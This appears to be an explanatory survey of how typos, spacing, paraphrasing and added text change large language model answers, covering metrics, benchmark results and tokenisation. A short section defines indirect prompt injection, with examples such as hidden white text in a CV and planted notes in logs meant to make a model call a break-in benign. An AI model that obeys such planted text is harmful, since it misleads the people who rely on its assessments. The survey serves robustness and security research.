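# Adversarial Perturbations in Prompt Data: How Accidental and Deliberate Input Distortions Change the Outputs of Large Language Models

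## What is a perturbation of prompt data, and how is its effect measured?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text in response. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. The input text is called the *prompt*, and most prompts have two parts. The instruction states the task, such as "Decide whether this review is positive or negative". The *prompt data* is the material for the task, in this case the review. It could also be an exam question, a patient's message, a computer program or server logs. Whoever writes the instruction often has no control over the data, which may come from customers, the web or someone else's machine.

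A *perturbation* of prompt data is a change to the data that should not change the correct answer. For example, a model should still label a glowing review "positive" if one word is misspelled. Researchers measure a perturbation's effect by comparing the model's answers on the changed data with its answers on the original, called the *clean input*, which serves as the baseline. They study perturbations partly because much real text is carelessly written, and some of it comes from people who want the model to get the answer wrong.

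Before a model processes a prompt, software splits it into *tokens*, the units of text the model handles, which are often words or parts of words. A common word may be a single token, while the same word with a typo can become several fragments, so text that looks unchanged to a reader may reach the model as a rather different sequence. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes an IBM Research software library whose 68 kinds of change all rely on this fact. The instruction and the data also reach the model in one sequence. A developer can put a label between them, but the label is also made of tokens, and nothing in the format forces the model to treat a sentence in the data as data rather than as an instruction.

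### The test: the correct answer must not change

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a study of how sensitive models are to surface changes, accepts a change as harmless if it neither alters the expected answer nor removes information that the question needs. Whether an edit passes this test depends on the task. For example, adding a comment that falsely says a program checks its input passes if the task is to find the program's flaws, since those stay the same, but fails if the task is to summarise the comments, since the correct summary changes.

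Whether a typo changes a question's meaning can depend on the rest of the prompt. If "dessert" loses an "s" in "Which dessert is driest: trifle, mousse or shortbread?", the question literally asks about deserts. The three options still make the intended word clear, so any reader would pick shortbread. Without the options, it is a geography question, and a model that answers "the Atacama" has not made a mistake.

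Deleting a "not" is worse. "Which of these is not a mammal: whale, bat or shark?" has one right answer, shark. Without the "not", whale and bat are both right, but the answer sheet still lists shark, so a model that correctly replies "whale" is marked wrong. This can happen easily, because deleting small common words is a standard way to imitate hasty writing. Tran's library deletes such words but keeps those that express a question, a negation or a logical relation.

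To see how often bad cases slip through, Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 check 2,400 altered questions, drawn from the four kinds of change most likely to do damage. It found five failures, such as a broken-up "greater than". Three human experts labelled a smaller sample, and their verdicts matched GPT-5's 94% of the time. Tran applied a stricter test, using a different model to judge whether the meaning was the same. Only 74% of the word-level edits passed, though his test corpus held just six texts.

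People can also misjudge whether a change preserves meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) warned that judges may call two sentences "similar" merely because few words differ, and recommended asking them directly whether the meaning was preserved. In *BERT-ATTACK* (2020), three annotators gave the right label to 85% of altered film reviews but only 70% of altered sentence pairs, where the label depends on how the words of the two sentences relate. If people can no longer find the right answer either, some of a model's errors on the same text do not show a weakness in the model.

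### Kinds of change, and intent

There is no agreed list of perturbations. Romanou and colleagues use four groups, and Tran uses eleven families. To follow the evidence, it is enough to sort perturbations by what they do to the text. Each kind can occur whether or not anyone intends to affect a model.

| What the change does | How it happens by accident | How someone does it on purpose |
|---|---|---|
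| Damages the form (typos, stray spaces, odd capitals) | A customer types on a phone | A spammer misspells a word that a filter looks for |
| Rewords | Two patients describe one symptom differently | An author swaps synonyms until the label changes |
| Adds irrelevant text | An email arrives with its signature and legal footer | A seller buries a complaint in unrelated detail |
| Adds false claims or instructions | A comment still describes last year's version of the code | An intruder writes a reassuring note into a log |
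| Hides text from people | Copying from a web page brings invisible characters along | A job applicant adds white text on a white page |

Irrelevant text of this kind is called a *distractor*. In an *indirect prompt injection*, someone places instructions or false claims in the data so that the model will treat them as guidance. It is indirect because that person never interacts with the model and only leaves text where it will end up in a prompt. Tran excludes hidden instructions from ordinary robustness tests because they change the task. That is defensible, but they still count as perturbations under the answer test, because someone who asks for an assessment of a CV wants the same assessment regardless of any hidden white text.

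A perturbation is *accidental* if it arose without intent to affect the model and *deliberate* if someone made it for that purpose. The text alone may not show which it is. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), for example, uses the output of other researchers' attack algorithms to represent ordinary users' mistakes.

Intent still matters because it affects which changes occur. Accidental errors aren't chosen for their effect on the model, but an attacker picks changes that they expect to work or have already seen work. A *fixed* attacker writes the misleading text once, while an *adaptive* attacker revises it after seeing the model's response. The average effect of many random typos is a reasonable guide to accidental errors but can be badly misleading about adaptive attacks.

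### From two sets of answers to a number

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 clean questions correctly, and 88 when the same questions are perturbed. The *accuracy drop* is 2 points, and many reports would include only this figure.

When the two runs are compared question by question, the model got 83 right both times and 5 wrong both times. Seven answers went from right to wrong, and five went from wrong to right. So 12 answers changed correctness, but the score moved by only 2 because the gains offset most of the losses.

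A case whose answer differs between the clean and the perturbed input is a *flip*, and the *flip rate* is the number of flips divided by the number of cases. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) computes the flip rate separately for each strength of perturbation, since a single rate would not distinguish mild changes from severe ones. In the example, the flip rate is at least 12%. It could be as high as 17%, because the model may have changed from one wrong answer to another on the five questions it got wrong both times. Studies that count only changes in correctness miss flips of this kind.

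Tran reports that swapping easily confused words, such as "off" for "of", barely changed any model's average accuracy on 1,172 school science questions, even though about fifty of each model's answers changed.

Some researchers give the drop as a proportion of the clean score. In this example, that is 2 out of 90, or 2.2%. A fall from 20 to 18 is also 2 points but a proportional drop of 10%, so percentages from different papers may not mean the same thing.

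*Brittleness* uses the same data differently. Romanou and colleagues score each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong, then split the total variance of those scores into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The between-question part reflects that some questions are harder for the model than others. The within-question part reflects that the model gets the same question right in one form and wrong in another. Brittleness is the within-question part divided by the total. In the example, the 200 scores average 0.89, so the total variance is 0.89 × 0.11, or about 0.098. A question that is right once and wrong once has a variance of 0.25, and 12 of the 100 questions are like that, so the within-question part is 0.12 × 0.25, or 0.03. Brittleness is then about 31%. A high figure does not by itself mean a bad model, because when a model gets nearly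 everything right, the total variance is small and a dozen changed answers make up a large share of it.

When each question has several variants, researchers can report the *worst case* as well as the average. Suppose the model also answers the same 100 questions with extra spaces, getting 89 right, and in a reworded form, getting 84 right. Across all three perturbed sets, the average drop is 3 points and the worst is 6. Romanou and colleagues report this worst drop for each group of changes. A stricter measure gives credit for a question only if the model gets it right in every form; with just the clean set and the first perturbed set, that score is 83. Adding variants can make the worst case worse but never better, so worst-case figures are comparable only when the researchers tried a similar number of variants. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) notes a growing preference for reporting the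 whole range across variants instead of a single score that may be the best case.

Security work needs a measure of errors in one direction only. The *suppression rate* is the fraction of malicious items that a model labels benign after someone has altered the data. If 50 log excerpts each record a real break-in and the model calls 20 of the altered versions benign, the rate is 40%. This rate also needs to be compared with the model's error rate on the unaltered data. If the model already missed 18 of the 50, the alteration raised the rate only from 36% to 40%.

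### The model's own variation

A changed answer may not be caused by the changed text, though all of these measures assume it is. A model normally picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the model should always pick the most likely token and so give the same output each time it gets the same prompt. But *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) points out that outputs vary across identical requests even on hosted services that people expect to be deterministic.

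This variation differs a lot between models. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), two runs of the same test disagreed on 5.37% of items overall, with no disagreements for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 32 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Two runs are few, and temporary problems at the service that relays the requests would look the same as an unstable model. But if the same rate applied to the 100 questions, about five answers would have changed without any perturbation, which is a good part of the twelve.

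In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of rewording a prompt with the effect of rerunning it unchanged. They gave two Llama models and Gemini 3.5 Flash 150 tasks, each requiring a correctly formed request to another piece of software, and ran every task ten times at temperature 0. Only one to four of the 150 tasks (0.7% to 2.7%) changed result between runs. They then ran four lightly reworded versions of each task, five times each. Average accuracy hardly changed (71% to 73% for the smaller Llama), but different tasks passed under different wordings, and Chen and colleagues reported that the spread from wording was 11 to 58 times the spread from reruns.

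That multiple is too high because it compares differences on single tasks with differences between averages over 150 tasks, and averages vary less. The published figures allow a like-for-like estimate. For the small Llama, two wordings disagreed on roughly 2.7% of tasks, while two identical reruns disagreed on roughly 0.1%. For Gemini, the rates were roughly 3.4% and 1.2%, and for the large Llama both were roughly 1.0%. Changing the wording therefore had more effect than rerunning the same prompt for the small Llama and Gemini, but not for the large Llama.

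Running the clean input several times as well helps separate the effect of a perturbation from the system's ordinary variation, though it costs more money. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) suggests repeating the evaluation on fixed inputs, averaging the results, and using their spread to estimate the system's noise. *Code Roulette* (2025), a study of program writing, generated many programs from the original request before altering it. Romanou and colleagues ran each version once, and say their brittleness figures are therefore an upper bound on the effect of the perturbations alone.

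### History, 2004 to 2023

Deliberate perturbation is older than large language models. In January 2004, at a conference on spam at MIT, John Graham-Cumming showed that one machine-learning spam filter could learn which words to add to a message so that another filter would let it through. The same year, Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues analysed spammers who padded their messages with "good words". From 2014, Christian Szegedy and others showed that small, calculated changes to a picture could make an image-recognition system misclassify it. Text was harder to perturb because readers can see when a word has changed, whereas small changes to pixels can be invisible. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which replaced words to fool text classifiers, therefore had people re-label a mix of original and altered sentences to check whether the original labels still applied.

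Zhu and colleagues applied the approach to chatbots in 2023 with 4,788 altered prompts covering eight kinds of task. Some sources, such as systems-analysis.ru's *PromptRobust (benchmark)*, call the set PromptBench, but *PromptBench* (2023) is a separate software library. The changes were made at four levels, by altering characters, swapping words, adding sentences, and using phrasing typical of speakers of other languages. Word swaps did the most harm, with an average proportional drop in performance of 33% according to the results section and 39% according to the introduction. At least 85% of reviewers found the altered prompts acceptable. These results are a limited guide to the effects of careless typing today, for three reasons. The models, which included GPT-4 and the first ChatGPT, are now old. The algorithms searched for damaging changes, going through the dataset about 100 times on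 average to produce one altered prompt, so the drops are closer to a worst case than to the effect of a typical slip. Zhu and colleagues also altered the instruction, not the data. The same instruction goes out with every item in a dataset, so one bad word in it can spoil hundreds of answers, whereas a typo in one question can spoil only the answer to that question.

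## How much do typos, spacing and rewording change a model's answers?

Several studies newer than PromptRobust add ordinary errors and rewordings without first checking which ones lower a model's score most. They all find that typos lower scores, but by different amounts. With errors in one word out of ten, some models lose 2% or 3% of their score and others lose a third or more. The size of the loss depends on the kind of question, the language, and whether the errors fall on something the answer depends on.

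### Brittlebench: four groups of change, eight models

*Brittlebench*, by Romanou and colleagues, is the broadest of these studies. The figures here come from its October 2026 version, which replaces the one from March. The study used six public sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU (general knowledge), ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (questions that invite a popular misconception), MathQA (maths problems), GPQA (graduate-level science) and LogiQA (logical reasoning). It tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and six open-weight models (ones that anyone can download), three from the Qwen 3 family and three from the Llama 3 family. The label "8B" means that a model has 8 billion parameters, the numbers it learns in training.

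The changes fall into four groups:

- **Word-level:** typos, missing small words, spaces around punctuation, runs of extra spaces, merged words and split words.
- **Padding:** five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the text.
- **Augmentation:** a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase, added to the prompt.
- **Paraphrasing:** a new version of the question by GPT-4o, which changes the words, the sentence structure or both.

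The default settings give each word a 50% chance of a typo, which produces far more typos than most people would leave in a message. They don't change equations, though, and nearly all the altered questions passed the earlier check by GPT-5. Three annotators also rated the paraphrases from 1 to 5, and about 98% of their ratings were 4 or 5.

Each figure in the table is the largest drop in accuracy, in percentage points, within a group of changes. To find it, Romanou and colleagues averaged the accuracy for each change over the six benchmarks, then took the change with the lowest average.

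| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | −0.01 |
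| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

These are the worst cases, and a typical change lowers scores less. Claude's 6.49-point drop comes from runs of extra spaces. Typos lowered its score by 4.28 points and spaces around punctuation by only 0.19, and the average drop over all six word-level changes is about 3.2. For GPT-5, typos were the worst change, and the average drop is about 5.5. The gap between the two models is also uncertain. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the benchmarks to test how much the worst-case drops depend on the choice of benchmarks, the 95% interval ran from 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and from 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5.

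Every word-level change, augmentation and paraphrase lowered GPT-5's score by at least 3.5 points, even when the change was just an emotional phrase or spaces around the punctuation. Padding barely lowered it. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning may be that sensitive to wording, but a similar loss from such different changes could also come from some other difference between the runs, and one run per prompt can't rule that out.

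Putting quotation marks at each end of the text caused the largest drop in the table, cutting Llama 3.1 8B's score from 43% to 22%, about what blind guessing would score on questions with four options. This drop probably isn't a loss of knowledge either. Romanou and colleagues counted an answer only if the model put its letter inside a specified tag, so the model may often have failed to give an answer that could be counted.

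A separate analysis of Claude Opus 4.5 excluded questions without a readable answer. The model's accuracy on unaltered prompts was 92% in that analysis and 79% in the main results. The three most harmful word-level changes lowered accuracy by an average of 2.8 points in the separate analysis and 5.1 points in the main results. The main results also weight each benchmark equally, while the separate analysis appears to pool all the questions, which gives large benchmarks more weight. It isn't clear how much of the difference comes from unreadable answers and how much from the weighting.

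Romanou and colleagues found that the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 32B fell fairly steadily as they added typos, but fluctuated with extra spaces and line breaks. Combining two kinds of change usually lowered accuracy further. On MMLU, some pairs cut Qwen 3 8B's accuracy by up to about 45%, and applying the same two changes in a different order could alter the effect.

Two other tasks required the model to write out its answer. On HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, word-level changes cut Qwen 3 32B's score from 37% to 1% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 48% to 2%. The models had copied the damage into their programs. For example, if the prompt splits the name "number" in two and the model copies the split, the program won't run. It's debatable whether that is the model's fault, since a programming task depends on exact names in a way that a trivia question doesn't. On GSM8K, a set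 of school maths problems, padding cut Qwen 3 32B's score from 65% to 20%, but Llama 3.3 70B lost only about five points. Augmentation raised the Llama model's score from 54% to 66%.

### How much of the variation comes from wording?

Romanou and colleagues also calculate each model's brittleness. They call the variance between questions the item variance, and the average variance within a question the prompt variance, so that:

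total variance = item variance + prompt variance

Suppose a model answers two questions, each worded four ways. It gets the first right in all four wordings and the second right in two.

- **Total variance.** Six of the eight scores are 1 and two are 0, so the average is 0.75 and the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875.
- **Item variance.** The two items average 1 and 0.5. Each is 0.25 away from 0.75, so the item variance is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625.
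- **Prompt variance.** The first item's scores never change, so its variance is 0. The second item's variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The average of the two is 0.125.

The two parts add up to the total, and brittleness is 0.125 / 0.1875, or two thirds.

That figure may be too high, because each wording ran only once. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of getting the second item right however the question is worded. Four runs could easily give two right and two wrong answers, and the formula would then attribute all of the 0.125 to wording. The same four scores would also appear if two of the wordings always led to the right answer and the other two never did. Ten runs per wording would distinguish these cases, since in the first case every wording would get the right answer about half the time.

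The full formula therefore has a third part, for variation between runs of the same prompt. With only one run per prompt, that variation is counted in the prompt part, so the prompt part is an upper bound on the effect of wording. Sensitivity in general could be higher, because the prompt part leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another, and a harsher set of prompt changes would increase brittleness.

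With those caveats, brittleness was roughly one half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for Claude and GPT-5. It was above one half for MMLU and GPQA, whereas difficulty accounted for most of the variance on the other four benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues think models have become similarly good at MMLU and GPQA, so sensitivity to form now separates them. That seems plausible for MMLU. For the graduate-level questions in GPQA, guessing may be a better explanation for the smaller models, because a model that guesses will often change its answer when anything in the prompt changes.

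### Realistic typos in twelve languages

Random typos differ from the ones people make. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MulTypo, a program that imitates typing on the keyboard layouts of 12 languages. It can replace a letter with one from a neighbouring key, add a letter, drop a letter, or swap two adjacent letters if a touch-typist would type them with different hands. Longer words get more errors, mostly in the middle or towards the end. MulTypo does not alter numbers, whether written as digits or words, because a typo in a number can change the answer to a maths problem. It adds errors only to the data, not to the instruction.

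Zhao and colleagues tested whether the errors looked real by asking at least 15 people per language to judge sentences as natural or unnatural. English speakers judged an average of 10 of 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with fewer than 5 of 15 sentences with random errors. Arabic was the exception, with averages of 6.0 for MulTypo and 6.6 for random errors.

The team then put typos in 10%, 40% or 70% of the words and tested 18 open-weight models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families. The effect depended heavily on the task. The models were most robust when deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and typos in 10% of words hardly changed the Qwen models' scores. On multiple-choice reading questions, the same rate lowered their scores from just over 50 to around 45. Maths problems were among the most fragile tasks, with Qwen's score falling from around 40 on clean text to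 around 27 with typos in 70% of words.

The effect of typos also varied by language. With typos in a tenth of the words, the Gemma models lost 9% to 12% of their score in Arabic, Hindi, Bengali and Russian, but only 1.5% in German and 2.8% in French. In English they did slightly better than on clean text. Zhao and colleagues conclude that English is consistently among the most robust languages. That holds for Gemma and OLMo, but the Qwen models lost 5.6% in English and less than that in German, French, Russian and Arabic. The losses were most consistent in Hindi, at about 9% or 10% for all three families. The largest single loss was 17.5%, for Qwen in Bengali.

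Typos in an English sentence harmed Gemma's translations into other languages less than typos in those languages harmed its translations into English. This makes sense if the main difficulty is interpreting the misspelled sentence, since the models were probably trained on far more misspelled English than misspelled Tamil.

Zhao and colleagues also compared *base models*, which have only learned to continue text, with *instruction-tuned* versions, which are further trained to follow requests. The tuned versions scored higher on both clean and damaged text, but they often lost as many points as the base models or more. For example, the scores of Gemma's tuned models on maths problems fell from about 48 to 33 when 40% of the words had typos. Zhao and colleagues suggest that tuning may increase brittleness, but the evidence for that is weak, because a model with a higher clean score has more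 points to lose. The results do support the claim that tuning on clean prompts doesn't protect a model from typos.

The realism of the typos mattered a lot. Zhao and colleagues tested one small Gemma model with typos from MulTypo, random errors, and real errors taken from corrections in Wikipedia's edit history. When 10% of words had errors, the model's maths scores were 54 with MulTypo, 53 with the Wikipedia errors and 47 with random ones. At 70%, they were 39, 16 and 12.

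So studies that use random errors probably overstate the harm from ordinary typing, but MulTypo may understate it. Zhao and colleagues describe its effects as generally lying between those of the other two, but at 70% the model scored highest with MulTypo's errors on all five tasks. The Wikipedia collection is also an imperfect standard, because it includes some words replaced by others with different meanings, which do more harm than typos.

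### Errors that land on the answer

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that MulTypo is right to protect numbers. Zhu's team (led by Jiaqian Zhu, not the Zhu of PromptRobust) put one typo in each of a chosen share of words, either by substituting a neighbouring key or by swapping two adjacent characters. For comparison, they also added fillers such as "um" and "you know", which lengthen the text without damaging any words.

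With one word in ten affected, Qwen3.5 9B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with wrong-key typos and 56.9% with swapped characters, but only to 84.0% with fillers. The three other open-weight models, all of similar size, followed the same pattern, with character errors almost always lowering accuracy and fillers almost never doing so.

These drops are much larger than MulTypo's, probably in part because some of the typos change numbers. Jiaqian Zhu and colleagues looked at maths problems that a model had solved correctly in their clean form. When a character swap hit a number, 77% of the answers became wrong, compared with 33% when it didn't. But swapping the digits of 48 gives 84, which changes the problem and its answer, so a model that solves the new problem correctly is marked wrong. Changes like this aren't true perturbations, so part of the drop on GSM8K isn't a weakness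 in the model.

Damaged numbers can't explain all the errors, though. The models often answered wrongly even when the numbers were intact, and they also lost accuracy on tasks that have little to do with numbers. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, Qwen3.5 9B's accuracy fell from 89% to 73% when the prompts contained wrong-key typos.

The size of the effect is also less certain than the main results suggest. In those results, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 70% to 52% with wrong keys and to 42% with swaps. In a control experiment on 500 GSM8K problems with the same model and error rate, it fell from 69% to 64% with wrong keys and to 68% with swaps.

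Even the direction of the effect can vary when questions are very hard for a model. In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh put typos in 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in each question and tested small open-weight models. On MMLU, accuracy fell as typos increased, and the largest drop was 10.6%, for Phi-3.5-mini. On GPQA, which tests graduate-level science, the results were erratic, and Llama 3.1 8B did better with typos in half the words than on clean questions. The model was probably guessing on many of these questions, and the typos changed its guesses, some for the better.

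### Synonyms and sentence structure

People also word the same question differently without making mistakes. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on two kinds of rewording. Llama 3.3 70B either replaced words with synonyms or kept the words and changed the grammar, for example by turning an active sentence into a passive one. A program that analyses sentence structure first checked which grammatical changes were possible.

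On MMLU, synonyms lowered scores by an average of 7.72 points and grammatical changes by 1.64. On SQuAD, where the model has to find the answer to a question in a passage, the average drops were 3.38 and 2.72 on a score that gives partial credit. On AMEGA, a set of medical cases that a separate model marks out of 50 against clinical guidelines, they were 1.25 and 0.54.

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface patterns of words than on an abstract grasp of language. One of their examples suggests another explanation, which is that replacing words with synonyms can make a question harder for people too. The original question is about Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, and the right answer is "Hierarchy of needs". The synonym version changes that answer to "Ladder of necessities", and "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit".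 The original phrases are the names of theories and the replacements aren't, though a psychology student might still work out the right answer.

Kostić and colleagues told the rewriting model to keep technical terms, but it evidently didn't always do so. We can't tell from one example how often this happened. On SQuAD, however, where a rule prevented any change to the answer in the passage, substituting synonyms did only slightly more harm than changing the grammar, as we would expect if changes to technical terms caused part of the large drop on MMLU.

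### Why a model's paraphrase can look harmless

Brittlebench, by contrast, found that synonyms caused a substantial loss in only one model. When GPT-4o replaced words in the questions with synonyms, GPT-5 lost 4.8 points, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.08, and none of the Qwen models lost more than 0.6. Llama 3.1 8B gained 2.7 points.

The difference probably comes from what the researchers rewrote and how well. Kostić and colleagues rewrote whole items, including the answer options, while Romanou and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the question, and annotators rated its paraphrases highly. If a rewrite keeps the names of theories, changing the words around them may do little harm.

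Using a model to write the paraphrases creates a further problem. Romanou and colleagues point out that a model tends to standardise language, so its version may be easier for another model to process than the original. Models may also do better on text that resembles their own output. Either effect could hide some of the harm from rewording, which would explain why a few scores went up.

When people reword questions, they leave things out, use regional words and start sentences they don't finish. GPT-4o's paraphrases are tidier, so a small drop in performance on them shows that a model can handle this kind of rewording, but not how well it would handle a hundred people asking the same question in their own way.

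### Do rankings change?

People often use benchmarks to choose between models, so it matters whether a perturbation changes their ranking. Romanou and colleagues ranked six open-weight models on each benchmark before and after each perturbation, and the ranking changed in 63% of cases.

The 63% figure counts any swap, even between two models with almost equal scores. Some swaps would probably happen if the researchers reran the clean questions, and without such a rerun it's hard to say how much of the 63% comes from the perturbations. The similarity between the clean and perturbed rankings is a better guide. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, adding spaces around punctuation gave 0.91 and typos gave 0.82. Padding with quotation marks gave 0.67, and padding with line breaks gave 0.63. Padding can therefore reorder a ranking quite thoroughly, while the other changes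 mostly swap neighbours.

Kostić and colleagues used a different measure, Kendall's τ (tau), which depends on how many pairs of models swap places in the ranking. On MMLU, synonyms gave a τ of 0.98, which means that only two or three of the 253 pairs among the 23 models swapped. They call that ranking highly stable, although under Brittlebench's count it would be a changed ranking. On SQuAD and AMEGA, grammatical changes gave a τ of 0.87, or about 16 swapped pairs. These changes moved OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b from 14th to 9th place on SQuAD.

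Replacing words with synonyms lowered scores most on MMLU but changed the ranking of models least there, because nearly all of them lost a similar amount. A large average drop matters for predicting how well a model will work on messy text, but it may not affect a choice between two models.

### Questions to a search system

Many products use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a model answers from documents instead of from memory. A search program called a *retriever* finds passages that match the user's question, and the LLM reads them along with the question. A badly worded question can therefore cause errors in the search and again in the answer.

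Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, tested each stage of the pipeline separately. They took questions from two general-knowledge datasets and one biomedical dataset, and made five altered versions of every question for each kind of change. GPT-4o made the questions more formal, vaguer, or longer with useless detail. For example, it turned a short question about the date of the Cannes film festival into a long sentence about the festival's fame and its guests. A program added typos to 10% or 25% of the words.

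Formal wording harmed the search least. Typos harmed *dense* retrievers, which compare numerical representations of meaning, more than they harmed BM25, an older method that matches words. A misspelled word matches nothing, but the other words in the question still match exactly, which may often be enough to find the right passage. Useless detail harmed BM25 more, probably because every extra word can match the wrong passages.

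Perçin and colleagues then tested three LLMs of 7 to 8 billion parameters, both without documents and with only the correct ones. Typos made answers much worse when the models answered from memory. Giving them the right documents mostly fixed this, especially when the typos affected only 10% of words. Vague wording made answers worse in both settings, but some of the vague wording also changed the question. For example, replacing "rapper" with "artist" may allow more than one right answer.

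These results mean that testing the LLM alone can be misleading. Such a test may exaggerate the effect of typos, since the retrieved documents often compensate for them. It can also miss search failures, where a typo leads the retriever to the wrong passages and the model then answers faithfully from those.

### Are larger or newer models steadier?

One might expect the problem to go away as models improve. The evidence on size is mixed:

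| Study | Change | Models, from small to large | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanou and colleagues | Worst word-level change | Qwen 3 4B, 8B, 32B | 9.3, 8.5, 7.5 points |
| Romanou and colleagues | Worst word-level change | Llama 3.1 8B, 70B | 9.4, 7.1 points |
| Zhao and colleagues | Typos in 10% of words | Gemma 3 1B, 4B, 12B | 9.9%, 5.7%, 3.7% of score |
| Zhao and colleagues | Typos in 10% of words | OLMo 2 1B, 7B, 13B | 9.5%, 7.9%, 4.3% of score |
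| Zhao and colleagues | Typos in 10% of words | Qwen 3 1.7B, 4B, 8B | 5.7%, 8.2%, 5.7% of score |
| Kostić and colleagues | Synonyms, MMLU | 23 models | Larger models lost more points |
| Kostić and colleagues | Synonyms, SQuAD and AMEGA | 23 models | Larger models lost fewer points |

Larger models in the same family usually handle typos better, though none is immune. In Brittlebench the gain is small, with one Qwen model losing 9.3 points and another eight times its size losing 7.5. Jiaqian Zhu and colleagues found that swapped characters didn't affect a 70B model on yes/no questions about a passage but lowered its GSM8K score by 13 points.

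The synonym result on MMLU seems to contradict this largely because the smallest models' scores had little room to fall. One of the 23 models scored only 13% on clean questions, below what guessing would give, and synonyms didn't lower its score. Two others, with one billion parameters each, scored 26% and 39% and lost one and three points. Each of the remaining 20 models lost between 10% and 15% of its clean score, with no clear trend by size.

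There is less evidence about newer models. Jiaqian Zhu and colleagues compared GPT-4o, from 2024, with GPT-5.4, from 2026, on four benchmarks. Wrong-key typos in a tenth of the words lowered GPT-4o's score by 8.0 points and GPT-5.4's by 9.3. Swapped characters lowered them by 6.0 and 5.0 points. GPT-5.4 scored higher on clean prompts, 91% against 88%, but lost about as much as GPT-4o when the prompts were distorted.

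GPT-5.4 lost more with high reasoning, dropping 14.7 points with wrong keys and 8.7 with swaps. That is surprising, because a model that works step by step has more chances to notice a typo, and Romanou and colleagues found that such reasoning slightly reduced the drop for Claude Opus 4.5. The extra loss may be partly chance, since the commercial models in the GPT comparison answered only 100 examples, while the open-weight models answered 1,000. Typos that changed numbers may also explain part of it, because a model that reasons carefully from a wrong number will reliably reach a wrong answer.

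## Why can a change that readers ignore alter a model's answer?

A harmless-looking change can affect a model in two ways. It can alter the form in which the text reaches the model, as a typo or an invisible character does, or it can mislead the model through its content even when the text arrives intact. Researchers have studied the effects of form closely, partly by measuring what happens inside models. The explanation of why content misleads models relies more on reasoning than on measurement.

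### One wrong letter can change every token in a word

The software that splits text into tokens usually uses byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes. Developers start with single bytes (for English, single characters), find the pair that most often occurs together in a large collection of text, and merge it into a new token. They repeat this many thousands of times, and the software then applies the same merges in the same order to any new text. A typo can prevent an early merge and all the later merges that build on it.

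| What a reader sees | Tokens |
|---|---|
| apple | "apple" |
| apepl | "ap", "e", "pl" |
| apple (with an invisible character after each letter) | "a", ?, "p", ?, "p", ?, "l", ?, "e", ? |

The exact pieces vary between models. *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) gives the split of "apepl" and shows the pattern in the last row for the word "the". The question marks stand for the invisible characters.

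The model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers (12 in the smallest GPT-2, 32 in Llama 3 8B). In each layer, a step called *attention* lets each position take in information from the positions before it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token. A typo changes the tokens, and different tokens start with different vectors, so the calculation differs from the beginning.

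### Splitting unchanged text in unusual ways

A typo changes both the letters and the tokens, so either change could cause a drop in accuracy. To separate the two effects, researchers keep the text the same but split it into different tokens, which is called *retokenisation*. For example, a model that has a token for "cat" usually also has tokens for "c" and "at", so the same word can be given to it as one token or two.

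Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks, using randomly chosen ways of splitting the text into tokens. Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1%. When every character was a separate token, the models kept 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%, respectively.

Larger models lose less accuracy when words are split into unusual tokens. On GSM8K, Zhuo and colleagues split each word at a random point, which lowered the scores of Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.1 70B by less than one percentage point each. Single-character tokens lowered them by 2.7 and 5.3 points, but lowered the score of the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B from 59% to 24%. These tests mostly use English, and *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that the effect differs between languages.

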